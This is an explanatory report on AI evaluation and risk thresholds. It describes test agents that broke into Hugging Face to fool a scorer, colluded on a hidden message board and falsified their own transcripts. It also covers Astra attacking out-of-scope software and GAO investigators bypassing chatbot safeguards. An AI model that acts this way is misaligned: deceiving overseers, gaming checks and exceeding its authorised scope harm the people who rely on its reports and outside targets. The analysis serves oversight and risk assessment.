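In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two independent organisations published reports on the incident on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

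OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Many transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them.

The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages themselves. The AI readers used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and made many mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans produced ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine. None of these agents alerted anyone. METR also couldn't rule out that the AI readers had misled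 the investigators, since about 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can read transcripts competently even if it is an unreliable agent, because looking for one specified behaviour is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. METR's experience suggests that this applies less to open-ended questions. Its AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings.

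The choice of transcripts also affected what the investigators could learn. OpenAI at first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators could trace only three of 15 random messages about the attack to an agent in this set. OpenAI later traced six with a more detailed search. After METR pointed out the gap, OpenAI provided a much more complete set, and the investigators could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in it. They learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

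METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer of their test worked, rather than to steal answers. The test, ExploitGym, consists of hacking tasks, and its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of them are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents had worked out how to produce the required answers anyway, but they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had got the answers, and they hoped to find a way to fool it. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have simply submitted the answers.

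The numbers behind this conclusion are not very strong. An AI reader labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, but 89 were also interested in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR did not inspect these labels in detail and believes the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Better evidence is that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, so they had little reason to steal any.

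The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July. The scope METR had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Deciding whether to keep using these models would depend heavily on all three.

### How far to trust visible reasoning

METR's account of the agents' motives relies heavily on what the agents wrote before they acted. This visible reasoning, or chain of thought, may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour. For example, if testers accidentally leave the answer to a question in a file name, the model may choose that answer because of the file name and then write a derivation that never mentions it. A reader would mistake the derivation for the real cause. Dubois and colleagues cite several studies of this problem, including a 2023 paper by Turpin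 and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

Training may also affect how informative the reasoning is. If a developer penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing it down without changing its behaviour. The agents in the Hugging Face incident put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions but made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it could be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. The reasoning of another developer's models might reveal much less.

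Visible reasoning can still be useful evidence if readers check it against what the model did. The agents' stated belief in a strict scorer passes this check. Agents that could already produce the right answers spent days looking for ways to disguise where the answers had come from, which would make no sense without that belief.

The same check can show that the reasoning is incomplete. METR's searches found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans, yet some agents submitted malicious files and code to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions. A reader of the reasoning alone could have concluded that the agents weren't trying to deceive people. Written evidence of a harmful plan should therefore count for much more than the lack of such evidence.

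The record of actions can be unreliable too. Agents had falsified the commands or results of tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An institution that wants to check a model's reasoning against its actions needs a record of those actions that the model cannot change.

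## Relating a measured capability to a threat model

A sound score and a careful reading of the transcripts show what a model did, but not whether anyone could cause more harm with the model than without it. To judge that, an institution has to work out who would use the capability and what else would have to happen for them to cause harm.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model has six parts: an actor, the actor's resources, the steps to the harm, the obstacles at each step, the defences, and the size of the harm. In the invented case, the actor is a criminal gang that wants money. Its resources include stolen passwords and a few people with technical skills. The steps are to enter a firm's network, move through it to the important files, and extort a payment. The obstacles are whatever makes these steps difficult even when nobody resists, such as unfamiliar software. The defences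 are the measures other people take to stop the gang, such as the firm's security software and the AI developer's bans on suspicious accounts. The harm includes the ransom and the business the firm loses while its computers are down.

No single profession can estimate all six parts, and few institutions employ everyone they would need.

| Part | Typical evidence | Who can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
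| Actor | past cases, court records, intelligence | police and intelligence analysts, terrorism researchers |
| Resources | criminal market prices, budgets of earlier groups | the same analysts, financial investigators |
| Steps | reconstructions of past attacks | people who do similar work legally, such as penetration testers or laboratory scientists |
| Obstacles | trials that record where people get stuck | practitioners who train beginners, researchers who run such trials |
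| Defences | incident records, exercises with live defenders, tests of safeguards | security teams, public health officials, safeguard testers |
| Size of harm | insurance claims, disease models | insurers, economists, epidemiologists, engineers |

The evidence is much better for some threats than for others. Gangs extort small firms often enough for insurers to know roughly what an attack costs, but nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted biological attacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that the first risk models for such threats have to rely heavily on expert elicitation, which means questioning specialists in a structured way to obtain probabilities.

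Once analysts have written out the parts of a threat model, they can check which ones a test covered. On Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest cyber range, the models started with a connection to the network and had to obtain an administrator's password hash. That task covers only the middle of an attack. In a statement that Mathur quotes, UK AISI points out that a real attacker would also need to get in, and to avoid or outpace any security team. Help Net Security adds that UK AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and that the network lacked the cloud services most organisations use.

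In other respects, the test may have been harder than reality. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). A single realism rating would hide this mix of easier and harder conditions. UK AISI plans to test the next version from one starting position outside the network and one inside, which would give separate evidence about two of the steps. The institute has worked backwards from threats to design tests before. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that it began building its own ranges because ordinary hacking puzzles were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

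### Capability, uplift, propensity and risk

A capability is something a model can do under stated conditions, whereas uplift also depends on what a particular person could already do without the model. Propensity is how a model tends to behave when it could act in more than one way. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its size.

A model that flawlessly explains something every textbook explains provides almost no uplift, while a much weaker model may provide a great deal if it corrects the one mistake that defeats most beginners. Some models may be able to break into networks but never do so unless a user asks. This would reassure a company worried about its own AI agents, but not one worried about criminals. Even a large uplift adds little risk if hardly anybody wants to commit the crime or defenders reliably stop it.

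It also matters whether an institution expresses uplift in percentage points or as a ratio. If a model raises novices' success rate from 1% to 5%, the gain is only 4 percentage points, but the same number of attempts will produce five times as many successful attacks. If it raises the rate from 50% to 60%, the gain is 10 points, but successful attacks increase by only a fifth. The 30-point condition in the sample text by McCaslin and colleagues would not, on its own, be met by a fivefold increase from a base as low as 1%.

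### Why a test of one step cannot settle the risk

A simple formula connects these ideas:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

Suppose the gang attacks 100 firms a year, succeeds against 5% of them, and causes $200,000 of damage with each success. The expected harm is $1 million a year. If an AI model doubles the gang's success rate, the expected harm rises to $2 million. If the model also saves so much work that the gang can attack 300 firms, the expected harm rises to $6 million. A test that measured only the success rate would miss most of the increase.

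The chance of success itself usually depends on several steps. The following illustration uses invented numbers for an attack with four steps, all of which have to succeed:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all four |
|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 0.8% |
| 60%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 1.6% |
| 100%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 2.7% |
| 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 13% |

If an attack requires four independent steps, each with a 30% chance of success, raising the first step to 60% doubles the chance of completing the attack, while raising all four to 60% multiplies it by 16. A benchmark that covered only the first step would give the same result in both cases. A model that made the first step certain to succeed but did not help with the others would increase the overall chance by a factor of only 3.3.

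How much a model's help with one step of an attack increases risk depends on how often attackers already succeed at that step. If they succeed 90% of the time, even a perfect model can multiply their overall chance of success by only about 1.1, compared with up to 33 if they succeed 3% of the time. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* recommends using risk models to find such bottlenecks, so that researchers can build benchmarks for them. Even a striking result is hard to interpret without knowing where the bottlenecks are. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy tasks of one suite rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. That increase could matter a great deal for an attack that had been failing for lack of exactly these skills, but very little if the obstacle was money.

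Multiplying the success rates of the steps is valid only if each rate is the chance of success for people who have completed the previous steps. Suppose researchers give each of the four steps to a different group of 100 novices, and 30 people in each group succeed. If success is a matter of luck, about 0.8% of novices would complete the whole attack. But if 30% of novices are talented enough to succeed at every step and the rest fail at every step, 30% would complete it. Researchers have to follow the same people through the whole sequence to tell these cases apart.

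### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of a biological threat model. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks without human guidance. Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed the core of a workflow that stands in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The trial tested what the models could contribute with their safety classifiers switched off.

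Four participants with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%). So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

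The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Other findings also point to a modest benefit. Of the participants with AI, 69% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55% of the others, and the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

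Computer-based tests had suggested a much larger effect. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), points out that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models did better than both experts and novices with only the internet, but on computer-based tasks rather than at a laboratory bench.

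Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how much AI helps novices because experts write the questions, in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. In molecular cloning, the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than those without it, but the two groups requested the right materials about equally often. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

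The trial gives no direct estimate of newer models' uplift. Participants started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and received GPT-5 only partway through. A later model that made fewer mistakes in molecular cloning could remove one of the main obstacles, and novices may also have become better at using AI. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes it as a "snapshot" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the researchers warn against treating their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

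Some of the results will stay useful for longer. The success rates of the group without AI show how difficult the tasks are for novices, and they don't depend on which model is current. Evaluators can also use the records of where participants got stuck to decide what to test in a new model. But the trial covered only part of the threat model. The researchers provided the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. They also studied novices working alone, so the results provide little evidence about trained biologists or organised groups.

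A developer therefore can't use the trial to justify a rule-out for a 2026 model. A critic also can't infer large laboratory uplift from the newer model's benchmark scores alone, since the same inference would have been wrong or greatly exaggerated in 2025. Both need new trials, which take a long time. Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, six months after the last session. In METR's post, the trial author notes that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

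### Viable plans without a comparison

In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published the results of covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. That spring, its investigators had used each chatbot to plan an imaginary attack involving either explosives or the electrical grid. All four chatbots resisted at first, but the investigators bypassed the safeguards and obtained usable information from each within 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that outside experts confirmed to GAO that the attacks would have had an effect.

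GAO judged the plans largely viable but did not measure uplift. Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline for what users could do without a chatbot, so it could not determine how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of its investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that GAO also agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons between the chatbots.

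OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators. This is a serious problem for applying the results to novices. MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. They could also ask experts whether the plans would work. A lone attacker with no training might have failed to recognise which answers were good, as many of the laboratory participants did.

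GAO could have measured uplift by giving a second group of similar investigators the same assignment with a search engine but no chatbot. Experts could then have rated all the plans without knowing which group had written each one. If both groups had written equally good plans in 12 hours, the chatbots would have contributed little. If the second group had needed several weeks, the chatbots would have mattered even if all the information was already public.

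The tests are more informative about defences. One developer told GAO that its chatbot had refused about a third of more than 300 prompts, redirected another third towards something less harmful, and given benign answers to the rest. Yet GAO concluded that the investigators had got what they wanted from every chatbot. An attacker can rephrase a request many times and needs only some of the answers, so the share of refused prompts is a poor measure of protection. An institution that relied on refusals to stop persistent users should revise its threat model.

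All four developers said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, but nobody had independently verified this, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail to reproduce the results and potentially strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

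### Which threat model a test represents

In its September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI gave the model simulated security work and recorded how often, without being asked, it attacked software outside the scope of the assignment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity.

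In the Astra simulations, nobody asked the model to attack the out-of-scope software, so the 29.2% measures propensity combined with the ability to carry out the attack. Even in this configuration, the result doesn't show how much the model would help a criminal who got round the safeguards and asked for such an attack outright. AISI does have that kind of attacker in mind in some of its capability tests, where it turns off the classifiers and allows internet access to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. OpenAI also lists protections against cyber abuse separately from protections against unauthorised actions in its account of preparing Astra for release.

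The configuration better represents a model that exceeds its instructions where the classifiers are off, such as in a laboratory that tests dangerous capabilities or a security firm with special access. AISI experienced this threat itself in the incident with Mythos 5, which happened during a cyber evaluation with the classifiers off and internet access on. AISI disclosed that the agents had directed actions at real people and organisations. It had chosen these settings to imitate human attackers, but they also gave the agents more freedom to misbehave.

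The results are much weaker evidence about ordinary customers, who use the model with its classifiers on. According to AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), these safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

The 29.2% figure comes from scenarios that AISI wrote itself. Most of them began with a summary of earlier work, a feature that had played a part in AISI's own incident. The figure is therefore not the probability that a real assignment will end in an attack, even where the classifiers are off. To estimate the risk, an analyst would have to know how often real assignments resemble these scenarios, how often other protections would stop an attack, and how much damage it would do. When AISI stated explicitly that only the listed, local systems were in scope, the model completed attacks only occasionally,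 so the risk may be higher for users who leave the limits vague.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. A model that recognizes the simulation might behave better than it otherwise would, as in other tests, but it might also attack more freely because nobody can get hurt. AISI concludes only that the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

GPT-5.5's score of zero could reflect better behaviour or a lack of skill, since a model that can't complete an attack scores zero even if it is inclined to try. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. In a workplace where a person refused such requests, Astra's attack rate might be considerably lower.

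### From benchmark scores to estimates of risk

In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it contains 600 chemistry questions that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Existing benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests, which a careful attacker would avoid making. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best was about 67% accurate. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was potentially dual-use.

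DualChem adds evidence about both capability and safeguards, in a field where questions are hard to classify as safe or dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training. One of its researchers said that the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice gets from the models, but accuracy alone doesn't measure this. A novice might find the same answers in a textbook, or might be unable to tell the correct two thirds from the incorrect third. Researchers would have to compare people with and without the models to measure uplift, and somebody would also have to fill in the rest of the threat model to estimate risk. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government has to do the analysis and make the policy decisions.

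The non-profit SaferAI and researchers from RAND, Irregular and several other organisations have tried to relate measured capabilities to threat models for cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine risk models in which uplift depends on benchmark performance, and a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method. The researchers hope to help security teams choose defences, developers make deployment decisions, and policymakers set risk thresholds.

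Basic modelling of this kind starts from one attack scenario. Assuming attackers have no AI, analysts estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the harm per success. Specialists then judge how each number would change if attackers had a model with a particular benchmark score. For example, they might decide that a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles would raise attackers' chance of moving through a network from 30% to 45%. Because specialists usually give ranges, a computer picks a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the estimate is.

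That spread can be very large. Suppose the best estimate for each of the four steps in the earlier illustration is 30%, but each could be wrong by a factor of two, so the true value is between 15% and 60%. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel out, and the overall chance of success is probably between about 0.2% and 3.2%. If the specialists are too optimistic or too pessimistic about every step, it could be anywhere from 0.05% to 13%. Uncertainty about the number of attempts and the harm per success adds to this.

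The laboratory trial suggests that specialists do err in the same direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) who did not yet know the results. Hong and colleagues report forecasts that 12% of participants without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core sequence. The first forecast was almost twice the actual rate, and the second was about five times the actual rate. Using these forecasts in a risk model would have meant assuming that AI more than doubled novices' success rate. Surveying more people with the same misconceptions would have made the estimate look more reliable without making it more accurate.

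Supporters of quantitative modelling point to nuclear power, where regulators also use expert elicitation. But nuclear engineers can check many of their estimates against records of how often pumps and valves fail, and attackers, unlike equipment, look for ways around new safety measures. Laboratory tests have also found a weak link between benchmark scores and uplift, so a model that outperforms virologists on written questions may still give a beginner little help with laboratory work.

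These objections apply equally to judgements that don't use numbers. An official who calls a risk "moderate" also makes assumptions about the steps, the attackers and the defences, but nobody else can check them. With a quantitative model, analysts can vary one assumption at a time and see which ones change the risk estimate most. They can then ask testers for measurements to replace those assumptions. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* expects evaluations and uplift studies to gradually replace expert opinion in this way.

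Measuring a single step is rarely enough. If a trial showed that one of the four steps succeeds 25–36% of the time, and the other three remained as uncertain as before, the estimated success rate for the whole attack would narrow only from 0.2–3.2% to about 0.2–2.7%. At present, such threat models are therefore more useful for deciding what to test next than for deciding whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold.

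## Thresholds and the updating of a risk assessment

Developers have to make decisions about a model long before anyone can reliably quantify the harm it might cause. Safety frameworks make this easier by substituting the narrower question of whether the model has reached a stated level of capability. The answer depends on how the framework defines that level, what evidence the developer collects, and who makes the final judgment.

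### How the frameworks reach a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development too.

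The first evidence comes from automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance what score on these tests would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which also considers how sound the tests were. The panel can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study. If it decides that the model has crossed the threshold, it reviews a second report on how harm could occur and how well the safeguards would prevent it.

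The panel only makes recommendations. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the panel. The same person appoints the panel's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, and no other body in this procedure can overrule the CEO.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It does not specify tests or passing scores. Anthropic dropped prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks and its best tests kept changing. Instead, its specialists argue from all the available evidence in a risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months. After colleagues criticise the draft, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer,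 who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

Crossing a threshold commits Anthropic to less than it once did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It commits to delays only if a model crosses its automated research threshold and either Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors demonstrably have strong safeguards. It remains free to pause in other circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments the company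 would not follow, but expresses concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Both companies may also take their competitors' models into account. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must then announce the change, remain more protective than that developer, and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on such a comparison. When either company calls a risk acceptable, readers should therefore check whether it does so because the risk is small or because other models already pose it.

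The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level, so that there is time to prepare. When a model has reached a level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before general release.

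The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires them to define risk tiers in advance and explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. When they compare a model with the tiers, they have to leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected, so they can't treat a model as safe merely because its score falls just short of a threshold. They may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they have to add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and assess the risks again. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Code and with a Californian law.

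### Reached, ruled out, or neither

A developer can find that a model has reached a threshold, that the evidence rules this out, or that the evidence does not rule it out. The third finding means that the tests were too weak, or their results too mixed, to justify either of the other two.

A numerical example shows how this happens. Suppose that, before testing, a developer believes there is a 10% chance that its model is over a threshold. The test misses 30% of models that are over the threshold and raises a false alarm for 5% of those that are not. Out of 1,000 models in this position, we would expect:

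| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models over the threshold | 70 | 30 |
| 900 models under the threshold | 45 | 855 |

If the test is negative, the model is one of 885, of which 30 are over the threshold:

P(over | negative) = 30 / (30 + 855) ≈ 3.4%

If the test misses 60% of models over the threshold instead of 30%, the probability falls only to 60 / (60 + 855), or about 6.6%. The developer would see the same negative result in both cases.

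Whether 3.4% is low enough for a rule-out depends on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would be 50 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. Leaving the safeguards off then makes sense only if the probability that the model is dangerous is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. At 3.4%, the developer in the example should add the safeguards even though its model is very probably under the threshold.

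In practice, nobody knows the miss rate, because measuring it would require a set of models already known to be over the threshold, and none exists. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation effort as a lower bound on a model's capabilities because elicitation methods keep improving. More tests help if they fail for different reasons. Two independent negative results from the better test would reduce the probability that the model is over the threshold to about 1.1%, but if a poor harness spoiled the first test, a second test with the same harness would add little.

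As models improve, it becomes harder to rule out that they are over a threshold, for two reasons. First, developers start from a higher probability that a model is over it. With a prior of 50% instead of 10%, the same negative result from the better test leaves a 24% chance that the model is over the threshold. Second, tests saturate, meaning that most strong models score close to the maximum. Suppose 95% of models over the threshold get a top score, but so do 80% of those under it. A top score then raises a 10% probability only to about 12%. The test used to be informative because models failed it, but now the developer needs harder tests, which often involve human experts and take much longer. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research.

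How a developer treats the third finding, "cannot be ruled out", affects its incentive to test well. If the finding has the same consequences as "not reached", the developer benefits from weak testing, because less thorough tests find less. If it has the same consequences as "reached", some harmless models will be restricted, but the developer has a reason to pay for better tests. OpenAI's framework does not list the third finding among the panel's options, but it commits the company to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination.

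### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

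OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, but it did not publish the scores. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

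OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes this monitoring. When the monitoring system detects a probable violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It gave the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra as reasons for slowing down, so the pause was not a response to the threshold finding alone.

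On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the test material had been in Astra's training data. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra found a way to take control of a computer through a well-protected browser and another to gain full control of a well-protected operating system.

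This is strong evidence of the kind of ability the first condition describes, but weaker evidence that the model can do the same to "many" critical systems, since OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system. This gap means only that OpenAI may have been more cautious than its framework required, though it would be a serious problem if OpenAI were using this evidence to rule the ability out.

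OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relied on its safeguards. In tests that try to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, which is why OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors accounts. It initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders. To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks with decoy targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

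UK AISI's supply-chain simulations later in September were less favourable to Astra. The two sets of results may be consistent, because OpenAI emphasised that the model respects explicit restrictions, and such restrictions also made the attacks rare in UK AISI's simulations. But a decision-maker who had seen only OpenAI's results would have been too confident that Astra stays within its assignment when the limits are vague.

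OpenAI disclosed much less about how it made these decisions. It did not mention in any of its three posts what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, whether the CEO had followed the recommendation, or whether the board had reviewed the outcome. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI has to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still planning the revision, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a rewrite of its main security document. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra.

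OpenAI had introduced many new controls by then, and on 1 September it explained what the safeguards had to prevent, but not how reliably they had to do so. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had already objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and were therefore not much of a commitment.

The next decision was based on the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Capability thresholds alone would not have led to this decision, because a model can become less obedient without becoming more skilled. The framework allows for it because a developer that relies on a model's obedience as a safeguard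 has to show that the model is obedient. The CEO or the CEO's delegate would have made the final decision. Outsiders would need both models' failure rates on the same tests, and the rate OpenAI was willing to accept, to judge whether OpenAI had become stricter or the new model was much worse than the earlier Astra.

### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds in this field. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not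 reached CB-2.

In the CB-1 decision, for example, Anthropic treated a threshold as reached because it could not rule that out. It wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and it applied the corresponding protections anyway. This was a relatively small change, since recent models already had most of them.

CB-2 was harder to assess. An exercise in plant biology, chosen because it required similar skills without creating a weapon, came closest to showing that the model had reached this threshold. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work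 would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

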